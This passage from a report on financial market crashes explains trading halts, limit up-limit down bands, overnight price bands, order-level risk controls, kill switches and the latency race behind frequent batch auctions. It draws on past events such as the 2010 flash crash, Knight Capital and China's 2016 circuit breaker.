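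Exchanges and data providers would also use status codes. If firms had received the message "public feed 20 seconds late, direct feed normal" on 6 May 2010, they would have known that the mismatch came from a delay and not from false prices. The public feed labelled trades as late only once they were 90 seconds old. Firms, exchanges and regulators would need to agree on much shorter thresholds and on what each should do when a delay exceeds them.

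The authority to intervene is harder to agree on than data. Someone must be allowed to act on incomplete information and know that a reasonable mistake will not end their career. In the sterling crash of 2016, many firms needed a manager's approval to restart their systems. A plan can name the person who decides, a deputy for nights and holidays, and the action to take if neither answers within a set time.

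Finally, the organisations need to rehearse together. Tyler Capital's exercise tested one firm and its lawyers. A joint exercise would add an exchange, a clearing house and a regulator, give each only the data it would have in a real crash, and time how long they took to agree. It could reveal ordinary obstacles, such as an old telephone number or two meanings of the word "halt", before they delay the response to a real crash.

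### How much time people would have

No experiment has measured how quickly organisations with such a system could respond to a market crash. Past events allow a rough check, assuming the organisations could notice, agree and act within two minutes of the start. The last column uses Tyler Capital's half hour for comparison.

| Event | Approximate length | Left after 2 minutes | Left after 30 minutes |
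|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs shares, 2008 | under 0.4 seconds | none | none |
| Sterling, 2016 | 38 seconds | none | none |
| E-mini, 2010 | 4.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | none |
| US Treasuries, 2014 | 6 minutes | 4 minutes | none |
| Citigroup, 2022 | 14.5 minutes | 12.5 minutes | none |
| Crypto, 2025 | 40 minutes | 38 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Knight, 2012 | 45 minutes | 43 minutes | 15 minutes |

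A two-minute response is optimistic because it assumes that people recognise the event as soon as it begins and that somebody has the power to act. Nobody had that power in the crypto crash, because no common authority could stop all the exchanges. The table still shows that the benefit of joint awareness comes from cutting the response from half an hour to a couple of minutes. A further cut to one minute would not have helped in any more of the listed events.

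### The risks of a common picture

Trading firms have good reason to object to sharing live data. Suppose a market maker will hold at most 5,000 contracts, and its rivals can see that it already holds 4,800. They know it will soon stop buying and may have to sell, so they can sell first and buy back at a lower price. A firm that expects this will quote less, which reduces the liquidity the system was meant to protect.

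Confidential reporting would remove much of this danger. An exchange could collect positions and status codes through the private channels firms already use to send orders, and publish only totals. However, totals protect firms poorly in a market with three or four large market makers, because each can subtract its own figure and guess the others' positions. A central store of positions would also be a valuable target for thieves.

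A second danger is that a shared picture of the market could make everyone act alike. Traders who learned that market makers could absorb only 2,000 more contracts might all sell at once, and the warning would then help cause the crash. The AI trading agents that read the same false commentary showed how a shared error can push prices in one direction. The National Academies also warn that an adversary may corrupt data or feed false data into the system.

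Independent checks protect against a false picture, but in 2010 they also made firms withdraw. The best compromise is probably to share information about the condition of systems widely and information about positions narrowly. News that a feed is late gives nobody a reason to sell and may give some firms a reason to stay. Warnings about scarce bids could go only to the exchange or regulator that can order a pause. The few people who received this very sensitive information would need strict limits on their own trading.

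The objection about speed is the hardest to answer, because no display can help a person stop a crash that lasts 400 milliseconds. Human-factors researchers distinguish between a person in the loop, who approves each action, and one on the loop, who supervises a system that acts by itself. The National Academies accept that people on the loop cannot be expected to intervene before an automation error occurs. Those supervisors may still be able to switch the system off or change how it behaves from then on. In trading, therefore, people have to set the limits in advance and let machines enforce them.

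Joint awareness may be most valuable just after an automatic pause, when people must decide whether to resume trading. Firms that left the sterling market in 2016 stayed away for two to 30 minutes. In 2010 many firms held back because they did not trust the prices they saw. Some of them might have bought if they had received a credible message within the first minute that the public feed was late and the prices were real.

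## Trading halts and price limits

An exchange can halt trading before anyone knows what has gone wrong. It sets a price limit in advance, and its computers stop trading when the price reaches that limit, whether the cause is a typing error, a runaway program or real news. This saves the minutes people would need to diagnose the problem. But the rule also interrupts justified falls, and traders who expect a halt may change their behaviour before it starts.

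### How a pause can help

In continuous trading, a seller can trade only with whoever is bidding at that moment. Suppose several programs want to sell a total of 10,000 shares at any price, and slower investors who would pay $24.50 place bids for 2,000 shares a minute. If the programs sell immediately, most of the shares go to the few low bids already waiting. If the exchange halts trading for five minutes, the slower investors have time to bid for all 10,000.

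Exchanges usually restart trading with an auction, which collects orders and executes them together at the single price where the most shares can trade. In this example, all 10,000 shares could sell at $24.50. A pause also interrupts chain reactions, because programs that sell when the price falls receive no new prices.

Both benefits depend on buyers arriving. After bad news about a company's value, investors will bid less and the auction will correctly produce a lower price.

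### The US rules

The US has one set of halts for the whole share market and another for individual shares. The market-wide circuit breaker compares the S&P 500 index with its close on the previous trading day.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. to the close |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
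| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The 7% and 13% levels can each stop trading only once a day. If the index recovers after a 7% halt and then falls through 7% again, trading continues.

Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), which the exchanges run, restricts trades in individual shares and exchange-traded products, mostly ETFs, to a band around a reference price during the main session. The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) sets out the current rules. The reference price is the average price of each security's trades over the previous five minutes. The system updates it only after it has stood for 30 seconds, and only if the new average differs by at least 1%.

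| Previous closing price | Tier 1: large companies and heavily traded funds | Tier 2: most other shares and funds |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% either way | 10% either way |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less |

In the last 25 minutes of the day, the bands double for Tier 1 securities and for Tier 2 securities below $3.

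A Tier 1 share with a reference price of $25.00 has a band from $23.75 to $26.25. Suppose heavy selling pushes the lowest offer down to $23.75 at 11:00:00.

- The share enters a "limit state". Buyers can still trade at $23.75, but nobody can trade below it.
- If buyers take those offers or the sellers cancel them within 15 seconds, normal trading continues.
- If not, a five-minute pause starts at 11:00:15 on every US trading venue. An auction can reopen the share from 11:05:15.

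Under LULD, someone selling 1,000 shares receives at least $23,750 or has to wait, whereas without it the order might have reached a stray bid at $20.00 and raised only $20,000.

When prices fall, the lowest offer triggers the pause, so the disappearance of bids alone doesn't trigger it. If the highest bid drops to $22 while the lowest offer stays at $24.50, the share is in a "straddle state", and the listing exchange may pause trading but does not have to. There were over a million straddle states in 2025. The LULD Plan report treats them mainly as a sign of wide spreads, which is reasonable for most, but a collapse in bids would also start with a straddle state.

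A steady slide can also fail to trigger LULD because the band moves with the price. If the $25 share loses 25 cents a minute, it is at $22.50 after ten minutes, down 10%. Its average over the last five minutes is about $23.13, so the bottom of the band is near $22 and the share has not reached it. LULD also never paused trading in the simulated runs of *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* in which AI agents sold in response to a fake headline.

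LULD produced 97,195 limit states in 2025 but only 10,763 pauses, so 89% of limit states ended within 15 seconds. That is encouraging, although some of the quotes that triggered them would have disappeared quickly without any rule. About two thirds of the pauses were in Tier 2 company shares priced at $3 or more. Together, the roughly 1,000 Tier 1 companies had fewer than one pause every two days. The exchanges concluded that the bands needed no adjustment, but their report only counts events and doesn't compare them with similar price moves in a market without limits.

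### Auctions in Europe and pauses in futures

European exchanges generally respond to a sharp move in a share's price by switching the share to a short auction. Deutsche Börse's Xetra market, for example, sets one permitted range around the last traded price and another around the last auction price. If the next trade would fall outside either range, Xetra stops continuous trading and collects orders for a few minutes. The auction ends at a random moment, which makes it harder for a trader to manipulate the price with a last-second order.

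EU law requires exchanges to be able to halt or constrain trading after a large, sudden price move, but lets them set the thresholds. A share may therefore stop trading on its main exchange and continue on a rival venue, which cannot happen during a US limit up-limit down (LULD) pause.

Futures exchanges use both very short pauses, such as the five-second pause of 2010, and daily price limits. During the US trading day, CME's limits for S&P 500 futures match the share market's 7%, 13% and 20% levels, and futures trading halts when the market-wide circuit breaker halts share trading. Overnight, the futures can move no more than 7% in either direction, but trading can continue at or within the limit.

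| Mechanism | What triggers it | How long it lasts | How normal trading resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market-wide breaker | S&P 500 down 7% or 13% | 15 minutes | Auctions in individual shares |
| LULD | Best offer or bid stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds | At least 5 minutes | Auction on the listing exchange |
| European volatility auction | Next trade would fall outside a set range | Usually a few minutes | The auction itself |
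| CME Stop Logic | Chain of stop orders would move the price too far | Seconds | Auction |
| CME overnight limit | Price reaches the daily limit | Until the price moves back or the session ends | No auction needed |

### 24 August 2015

LULD had its hardest test on a Monday morning when fears about China's economy sent US shares sharply lower at the opening. Trading halted 1,278 times that day, according to The TRADE magazine's summary of the SEC staff's findings. SEC commissioner Luis Aguilar estimated that ETFs accounted for about 85% of the halts, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

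Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held. IVV, a large S&P 500 fund, fell at one point to about 26% below its previous close. SPY, which tracks the same index, fell by at most about 8%.

The dealers who normally close such gaps need to know what a fund's holdings are worth. Many shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange opened late that morning because staff were opening them manually, and LULD had paused others. Dealers who could not value a fund or hedge a purchase had good reason to stop bidding. Pausing the fund for five minutes helped little if its holdings still had no reliable prices afterwards.

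The pauses could also delay the recovery. When a fund reopened at a price far too low, that price became the centre of its new band. As the price rose towards the fund's proper value, it hit the upper edge of the band and trading paused again.

In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) found that trading paused in 302 of 1,569 ETFs. To examine which funds paused, they took a narrower sample of 926 and, for each measure they studied, compared the quarter of funds with the highest values to the quarter with the lowest.

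| Measure | How much more often the top quarter paused |
|---|---|
| Rise in trading volume in the first hour | 7 times |
| Loss of waiting orders in the first minute | 5 times |
| Correlation with the S&P 500 over the previous 40 days | 21 times |

Both heavy trading and missing orders contributed. The correlation result may reflect investors using broad funds as a quick way to sell US shares in general. A fund's size, usual trading volume and usual number of waiting orders did not reliably predict whether it would pause, so investors could not have protected themselves just by choosing a large, liquid fund. Gerig and Murphy used the pauses as a marker for extreme price moves, so their results explain where these moves occurred but not whether pausing helped.

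Of the 231 funds in the sample that had trading pauses, 180 had their first before 9:45 a.m., when LULD bands were twice their normal width. The wider bands were meant to allow for a volatile opening, but they also let prices become more distorted before trading stopped.

The exchanges later changed LULD in three ways. Two of the changes concern how trading starts or restarts, which had caused as much trouble that morning as the halts. If a security opens without a trade, its first reference price is now the previous day's close instead of an opening quote that could be misleading. Since a 2017 amendment, other venues have had to wait for the listing exchange's reopening auction before they resume trading, and the pause continues if the auction cannot find a price within a permitted range. The 2019 amendment that made LULD permanent also ended the double-width bands at the opening.

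### China, January 2016

China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 index of large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index reached both levels on the first day. Once trading resumed after the 5% halt, the index fell to the 7% level in about six minutes. On 7 January this took about two minutes, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

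The two triggers were too close together. A simple calculation shows how much this matters even if no trader reacts to the rule. Suppose an index moves randomly, with typical changes of 0.3% a minute, which is very turbulent. The chance that it falls at least d percentage points below its starting level at some time in the next t minutes is about

2 × Φ(−d / (0.3 × √t))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Over an hour, the chance of falling another two points, as in China, is about 39%. The chance of falling another six points, the distance from 7% to 13% in the US rules, is about 1%.

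But the same formula gives a less than 1% chance of the index falling two percentage points within six minutes, so random movement doesn't explain the speed of the second fall. Traders may have rushed to sell before the market closed, and China's securities regulator later said the breaker had shown some effect of this kind. Sell orders may also have built up during the pause because investors were worried about a weakening currency and the end, due that week, of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. Two days are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

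Something similar happened in the US on 27 October 1997, when the triggers were also close together, at falls of roughly 4.5% and 7%. The market reopened after a 30-minute halt, reached the second trigger about 25 minutes later and closed for the day.

### March 2020 and later uses

The current US breaker halted the whole market four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the COVID-19 pandemic.

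| Date | Time the S&P 500 reached −7% | Change at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

The index never reached the 13% trigger, so there was no rapid second halt like China's. On three of the four days, it closed below the level at which trading had halted. The economic outlook was getting worse, which no halt could change, so these lower closes were not a failure of the halts. A group of exchanges and other market participants reviewed the episode in 2021 and concluded that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market. The evidence that they calmed the market is limited, because the breaker stops trading in every US share at once and leaves none for comparison.

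After the US announced new tariffs in April 2025, another wave of selling tested limits in several countries. The S&P 500 lost about 6% on 4 April, just short of the first trigger for a trading halt. On 7 April, South Korea's main exchange blocked program selling for five minutes, and the Osaka exchange briefly paused Japanese share-index futures.

### Do traders rush towards a trigger?

The magnet effect is the tendency of prices to accelerate towards a limit because traders fear being unable to sell once the limit takes effect. An investor who must raise cash today may wait while the index is down 3%. At 6.8%, waiting risks a halt, so the investor sells immediately and brings the halt closer. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed that such early selling can make prices more variable and a halt more likely.

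*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) finds a similar effect in a model with optimistic and pessimistic investors. The optimists borrow to buy more shares. Because they can't reduce their positions during a halt, they cut them as one approaches, which leaves the pessimists to set the price.

These models show that the effect is possible, but measuring it is much harder because prices usually approach a limit on days when there is already a strong reason to sell. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) studied five-minute price changes in Taiwan, where shares could rise or fall by at most 7% a day. After allowing for the ordinary tendency of recent price moves to continue, they found clear extra acceleration as prices neared the upper limit but only weak evidence of it near the lower limit, which is the one that matters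 in a crash.

Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found no magnet effect in Spain. The result probably differs from Taiwan's because a Taiwanese share could stay stuck at its limit for the rest of the day, while a Spanish share went into an auction lasting about five minutes. Traders have less reason to rush if they expect to trade again soon. This explanation also fits the Chinese case, where the second trigger shut the market until the next day.

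A third approach compares shares whose trading was paused with similar cases where it was not. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) applies this approach to Nasdaq shares and the trading pauses introduced after the 2010 flash crash. In an invented example, volatility rises by 30% after a pause and by 20% after a comparable price move without one, so the method attributes only the extra 10 percentage points to the pause. The pauses tended to break price trends and helped the market find a new price, but volatility and spreads were higher afterwards. This is evidence against the popular idea that pauses calm traders. Their main benefit seems to be better information about what others will pay. The method works only if the comparison cases are similar, and the most extreme price moves have few good matches.

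### Does a halt move the pressure elsewhere?

If one market stops, traders may go to another that is still open. When CME paused sterling futures during the 2016 crash, currency dealers lost those prices, which may have made them less willing to quote. In March 2020, S&P 500 futures fell several times to their overnight limit, which was then 5%. SPY, a fund that tracks the index, was still trading before the opening and at times was down by more than that, because the limit had not changed what investors thought the shares were worth.

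The evidence from rival exchanges trading the same shares is more reassuring. *Coordination of Circuit Breakers?* (Clapham, Gomber and Panz, 2017) studied 2,337 volatility auctions at Deutsche Börse. Rival venues are a useful comparison because they faced the same news but had no halt. Trading on them fell during the auctions, and the study found no sign that volatility had spread there. A major reason was that high-frequency traders mostly stopped trading on the other venues when the main market stopped.

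These findings are compatible. Most traders in a German share look to its main exchange for prices and wait for it to reopen. Currency trading has no main exchange, and futures and funds are separate products with separate limits. A halt is therefore most likely to shift trading pressure elsewhere when a close substitute is still trading and has its own reliable source of prices. Less trading on rival venues also has a drawback, since an investor who urgently needs cash may sell a different share instead.

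### Price bands for the night

US exchanges planned to start overnight trading at 9 p.m. on Sunday 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Brokers and private venues already offered overnight trading, but it made up only 0.8% of trading in the second quarter of 2026. Analysts expected it to be concentrated in the shares of larger companies, and expected prices to be more volatile than in the daytime.

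The daytime LULD rules don't suit the thin overnight market. A share that trades twice an hour usually has no five-minute average. Lisa Balter Saacks of the surveillance company Trillium Surveyor argued in *Doubts linger over start date for 24-hour US stock trading* (2026) that daytime settings could cause constant halts at night.

The exchanges instead proposed bands that stay fixed from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. (SEC, *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment*, 2026). Each band uses two reference prices, the official close and the last standard-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower limit is 20% below the lower of the two, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher. Suppose a share closes at $50 and its last standard-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. is at $46. Overnight it could trade between $36.80 and $60, whereas a daytime band around $46 would run from $43.70 to $48.30.

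Cheap shares get much less protection because each limit must be at least $3 from its reference price, or $1 if the share closed below $1. If a share closes at $8 and is still at that price at 7:45 p.m., it can fall to $5, a loss of 37.5%. A share that closes at $2 has no effective lower limit because $3 below its price is less than zero.

Venues must prevent trades outside the bands, but reaching a limit does not trigger a pause. The exchange where a share is listed can choose to halt trading in it, and the halt then lasts until the overnight session ends. The exchanges ruled out reopening auctions because they expected too few traders for an auction to work.

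A year earlier, 74% of members polled by the exchange MEMX for *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (2025) had wanted LULD to cover all opening hours, including overnight. But MEMX's *Member Poll Results* recommended a different design, with moving bands for actively traded shares and fixed bands of 10% or 20% for the rest.

The main objection to fixed bands is that they can hold a price at the wrong level. If a company whose shares closed at $50 announced at 10 p.m. that it was insolvent, and the shares were then worth $10, nobody could sell below $40 until 4 a.m., and anyone who bought at $40 would lose $30 a share. In September, Clancy (2026) reported in *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned* that participants at an SEC roundtable had warned that the limits could leave shares at unrealistic values. The SEC had already approved the plan. According to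 its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), dated 5 August, nobody had commented on the plan.

The exchanges accept that the bands may hinder price discovery, but expect this to be rare. They tested this expectation on trades from Blue Ocean, an overnight venue that already rejects orders more than 20% from an evening reference price. Since rejected orders leave no trades to study, they counted securities that moved at least 18%. On an average night there was about one, and none in the S&P 500. But an average is a poor guide to the worst night of the year, when the limits would matter most.

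The critics are right about what happens after important news, but the harm should be modest at first because there is so little overnight trading. A greater weakness is that a program could push a large company's shares down by almost 20% in seconds without triggering a pause. That is about four times what the daytime band allows from its reference price. Staff at the listing exchange would have to judge, in the middle of the night, whether to halt trading.

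The exchanges describe these rules as temporary and plan to replace them by the end of 2027 with bands that move during the night and may be narrower. The first year will provide data that nobody has now, because no US exchange had traded shares overnight when the exchanges wrote the proposal.

### What a pause gives people time to do

The length of a pause determines who can use it. The table compares the main pause lengths with response times in earlier crashes, and the entries are estimates.

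| Length | What programs can do | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Send new bids and cancel old orders | Notice that trading has stopped |
| 15 seconds | Buy shares offered at the limit | Press a kill switch they have prepared |
| 5 minutes | Recalculate risk with prices from other markets | Check for news, look at their own orders and decide whether to bid |
| 15 minutes | Little more | Get a manager's approval, arrange cash and perhaps find a simple error |
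| Rest of the night | Little more | Contact the company and investigate |

A five-minute pause would have been too short for the Citigroup trader, who took 11 minutes to notice the mistyped order, and for Knight's staff, who had not found their fault after much longer. A pause is most useful to people who don't need to find the cause. For example, an investor who believes a company is worth $25 a share, and finds no bad news about it, can bid $24 without knowing who sold or why.

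Longer pauses would allow more investigation, but they would also give traders more reason to sell before trading stops. Investors would also have to wait longer to raise cash or reduce their risk. For a single share, a pause of a few minutes followed by an auction is probably a good compromise. A market-wide fall justifies a longer pause because firms have to check many positions and may need to move money between them.

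Several organisations are unlikely to agree on the cause of a crash within five or 15 minutes, so the rule for reopening has to work even when they have not agreed. LULD's rule, for example, extends a pause if the auction has not found an acceptable price.

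## Firm-level controls and rules that slow trading

A trading halt starts only after prices have moved a long way. A trading firm, its broker or an exchange can act earlier by rejecting a bad order before it reaches the order book. A kill switch can cancel orders that have already got through. Some exchanges and governments have also made trading slower or more expensive. Most of those rules are meant to address complaints that the fastest firms profit unfairly, and it is much less clear that the rules make crashes rarer.

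### Checks on each order

A program can compare every order with a few preset limits before sending it. Each limit catches a different mistake.

| Control | What it blocks | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | An order priced too far from the latest trade, for example by more than 3% | A stream of orders that moves the price, and the collar with it |
| Maximum order size or value | One very large order | Many small orders |
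| Credit or position limit | Any order that would take the total past a set amount | An error smaller than the limit |
| Message throttle | More than a set number of messages a second | A slow error |
| Repeat limit | A strategy that has run a set number of times without a person's approval | The first few runs |

The limits work best together. With a cap on order value and a throttle, a firm can calculate the most it could trade by mistake:

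largest exposure = orders per second × largest order × seconds until the orders stop

A program allowed to send 100 orders a second of up to $10,000 each can build up $1 million of unwanted trades a second. If staff need 14.5 minutes to notice and cancel, as at Citigroup in 2022, the total could reach $870 million. A position limit of $50 million would stop the same program after 50 seconds, even if nobody had noticed. Knight's runaway program in 2012 split its trading into small orders, so a limit on the total would have been far more effective than a cap on the size of each order.

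Limits have to be a compromise, because tight ones reject sensible orders on busy days, when clients most want to trade, and staff then get used to overriding them. A throttle must also exempt cancellations. Otherwise, a market maker that has used up its message allowance cannot remove outdated quotes.

These checks catch only orders that a firm would not want to send. The mutual fund company whose sale preceded the 2010 crash meant to sell 75,000 futures contracts, so it would have set its size limits high enough to allow the sale.

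### What US and EU rules require

Checks take time, so a firm that skips them gains a little speed. Before 2011, some US brokers let fast clients send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without checking them, a practice called naked access. The SEC ended this with the Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have automatic controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

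The rule lets each broker set its own limits. It was already in force when Knight failed, and the SEC's case against Knight was its first under the rule. The rule covers securities but not futures. For futures, the CFTC adopted broad principles in 2020 that make exchanges responsible for setting rules to prevent and limit disruption from electronic trading.

Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in 2014, applies to exchanges, clearing houses and some large private trading venues, but not to most brokers and trading firms. Covered organizations must test their systems for capacity and security, tell the SEC immediately about serious failures and keep backup sites. Their plans must aim to restore critical systems, including those that run trading halts, within two hours.

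The EU's rules are more specific. MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, has applied since January 2018, and a technical standard called RTS 6 sets out what firms must do if they trade by algorithm. Britain kept the standard after leaving the EU. Its main requirements follow the life of an algorithm:

- A firm tests a new or substantially changed algorithm away from the live market, then launches it with caps on such things as the number and value of its orders.
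- Every order passes a price collar, a maximum value, a maximum volume and a message limit. To override a block, risk staff must check the trade and a designated person must approve it.
- Staff monitor trading as it happens, and alerts must appear within five seconds of the event.
- Once a year the firm reviews its controls and tests its systems with twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.

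The firm in the example above could trade $5 million by mistake in the five seconds before the alert appeared, so the automatic limits matter more than the monitoring. The stress test checks whether a firm's computers can handle heavy traffic, but not how an algorithm will affect other traders or how they will respond to it.

### How well firms comply

The best recent evidence comes from Britain, where the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) assessed principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, against RTS 6. According to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*, most of the ten firms understood their obligations well, but compliance varied significantly. Supervisors found shortcomings in governance, testing, the launch of new algorithms and surveillance for market abuse.

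Reed Smith's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* lists the weaknesses in more detail. Some firms had outdated or incomplete documents, kept inconsistent records of their tests, put too few resources into surveillance, or had compliance staff with limited technical knowledge. At some, it was unclear who was responsible for the controls on trades. But A&O Shearman's *UK FCA multi-firm review findings of algorithmic trading controls under MiFID* (2025) notes that self-assessments and validation had improved.

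Unclear ownership is probably the most dangerous of these weaknesses during a crash. A firm can deal with a missing document the next day, but if its staff do not know who may change a limit or stop a program, they will lose minutes finding out. Poor test records would have mattered at Knight, where nobody checked that the new code had reached all eight servers.

The supervisors responded fairly mildly, giving each firm feedback and asking some for an attestation, a formal statement that the firm would make the required improvements or had made them. Two firms had to provide one, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request. This suggests the FCA was seriously concerned about a minority, though it may have preferred other methods for the rest. The review covered ten principal trading firms, so it provides little evidence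 about banks such as Citigroup, whose algorithms serve clients as well as the bank's own traders. It examined documents and procedures, which cannot show how often the controls would fail in live trading.

### Who may pull a kill switch

RTS 6 requires each firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all venues. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one program and leave the others running. Compliance staff must have direct access to this kill switch or be able at all times to reach someone who does.

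If a firm does not act, its broker can block it. EU rules require an exchange to be able to cancel a member's orders if the member's own systems have failed and it asks for help, or if the exchange or a regulator has suspended the member. The US Market Access Rule does not mention kill switches, but US exchanges began to offer them after Knight's failure.

The people furthest from the fault are often the most willing to stop the program, because they lose nothing by doing so, but they also know the least about what its orders are for. Some orders protect the firm from losses on its other trades. Suppose a market maker has bought $10 million of an index fund and its program is selling index futures to offset the risk. If someone pulls the switch when the program has sold $4 million, the remaining sell orders are cancelled and the firm is left with $6 million of unprotected shares. If the market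 then falls by 5%, the firm loses $300,000 that the cancelled orders would have offset.

A gentler switch puts the program into a "reduce-only" mode, in which it may send only orders that shrink its position. This would let the market maker finish its hedge. But the mode works only if the firm's record of its positions is right, and a firm may need the switch because that record is wrong. Knight's staff could see large positions in August 2012 without knowing where they had come from. In such a case it is safer to cancel all open orders and let a person, or a separate and much simpler program, hedge the remaining position.

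A kill switch does not reverse completed trades, so a firm that uses it late still owns whatever its program bought. A switch that is prudent for one firm can harm the market if many firms use theirs at the same time, as the automatic withdrawals during the 2010 flash crash showed.

### The race to trade at old prices

Controls on errors do not slow ordinary trading. The main economic argument for slowing it concerns stale quotes, which still show a price after news has made it wrong.

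Suppose a market maker offers 1,000 shares at $50.01, and a jump in index futures raises their value to $50.05. The market maker tries to cancel the offer while five other firms try to buy at the outdated price, a practice called sniping. Exchanges process messages one at a time, so the first to arrive wins. If all six firms are equally fast, the market maker wins one race in six. It loses $40 in each of the other five, for an average loss of about $33 per race.

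The market maker has to recover this cost from other customers. If it faces one such race for every 20 ordinary trades of 1,000 shares, it must earn an extra $1.67 on each ordinary trade, about a sixth of a cent a share. Investors pay this through a wider spread, even though nobody has made a mistake or has private information.

Aldridge describes the race for speed as a prisoner's dilemma. Firms would all keep more profit if they all stayed slow, but one that buys faster equipment can snipe the rest, so they all buy it. The economists Budish, Cramton and Shim, who made this argument in 2015, found that the typical price gap between E-mini futures and the index fund SPY lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profit from each gap hardly changed, so faster equipment had raised the speed needed to win the opportunity without competing it away.

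Ordinary trading records leave out the firms that lose these races, so they cannot be used to measure how common the races are. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill obtained the London Stock Exchange's message records for about nine weeks in 2015, which include failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. They counted a race when at least two firms tried to take or cancel the same quote almost simultaneously, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed.

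Each share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds and made up about a fifth of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The average race was worth about half a price step, but together the races amounted to a tax of roughly 0.5 basis points on all trading, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. The researchers estimated that ending the races would reduce the cost of liquidity by 17%, and that races were worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide.

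The London count is strong evidence that races exist and that a few firms win most of them. The global figure is much less certain because it extrapolates from nine weeks of data on one exchange to markets with different rules. The cost to an individual investor is small, but it adds up because it falls on so many trades.

### Frequent batch auctions

Budish and colleagues proposed to end the race for speed by having exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at one price. Arriving a microsecond before another order in the same interval would then give no advantage.

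In the example above, the market maker would usually have time to cancel. If it is 100 microseconds slower than its rivals, they can trade against its outdated quote only when the news arrives in the last 100 microseconds of the interval, which is 0.1% of the time. Even then, the rivals must outbid one another. Suppose three of them each want 1,000 shares and will pay up to $50.02, $50.03 and $50.04 per share.

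| Price | Shares wanted | Shares offered |
|---|---|---|
| $50.01 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| $50.02 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| $50.03 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| $50.04 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Supply and demand match at $50.04, so the market maker loses $10 instead of $40. With more bidders, the price would approach $50.05 and the loss would almost disappear. If several firms bid the same winning price, the exchange would divide the shares in proportion to their orders.

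The drawback is that trades must wait for the next auction, and no new price appears until then. A longer interval leaves prices out of date, while a shorter one brings back some of the race to trade first. Aldridge also cites a model by Du and Zhu in which the best auction frequency depends on when news arrives. One auction per announcement is enough for scheduled news, but most news comes at random, and auctions should then be far more frequent than the news.

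Aldridge's own simulation of 20,000 traders is less favorable to batch auctions. Total benefit to traders was 52% higher on an ordinary exchange than with batch auctions, and higher still in a dark pool. One reason is that urgent traders must wait half an interval on average. That delay is serious if an interval lasts minutes but trivial for the auctions that Budish and colleagues had in mind, where it would average 50 milliseconds. The size of the result therefore depends heavily on how much the simulated traders are assumed to dislike waiting.

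### Taiwan's change of system

Taiwan provides the best real-world test of batch auctions because its stock exchange used them for years and then gave them up. Between 2010 and 2014, it shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5. Twu and Wang, whose study Aldridge summarises, found mixed effects on how accurately prices reflected information, but better market quality overall.

In March 2020 the exchange switched to continuous trading. In a 2026 study also covered in Aldridge's survey, Lee and colleagues found that liquidity and pricing improved significantly for small and medium-sized companies, whose shares also rose more than expected. Large companies' prices became only marginally more efficient. The gains went disproportionately to faster traders, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more than before.

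So the change made markets more liquid but less equal. That fits the theory fairly well, because continuous trading rewards speed, but it contradicts the prediction that batching narrows spreads. The case is limited evidence for two reasons. First, Taiwan's auctions were 5 seconds apart, 50 times the interval in the example above, so they may have had the drawbacks of delay without showing what a much shorter interval would do. Second, the exchange switched on 23 March 2020, the day US share prices hit their pandemic low, so any comparison of the weeks before and after has to separate the effect of the new rules from that month's extreme turbulence.

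European venues run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading, but these are an even weaker test. They take their prices from the continuous market, so they cannot show how well auctions would set prices without it. A 2019 ESMA review found that traders had tied 99.9% of orders in these auctions to an outside price, and that about 80% traded at the midpoint of the continuous market's spread.

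### Speed bumps

A speed bump delays orders by a fixed or random amount without collecting them into batches. The US exchange IEX holds every incoming order for 350 microseconds, originally by sending it through 38 miles of coiled optical fibre.

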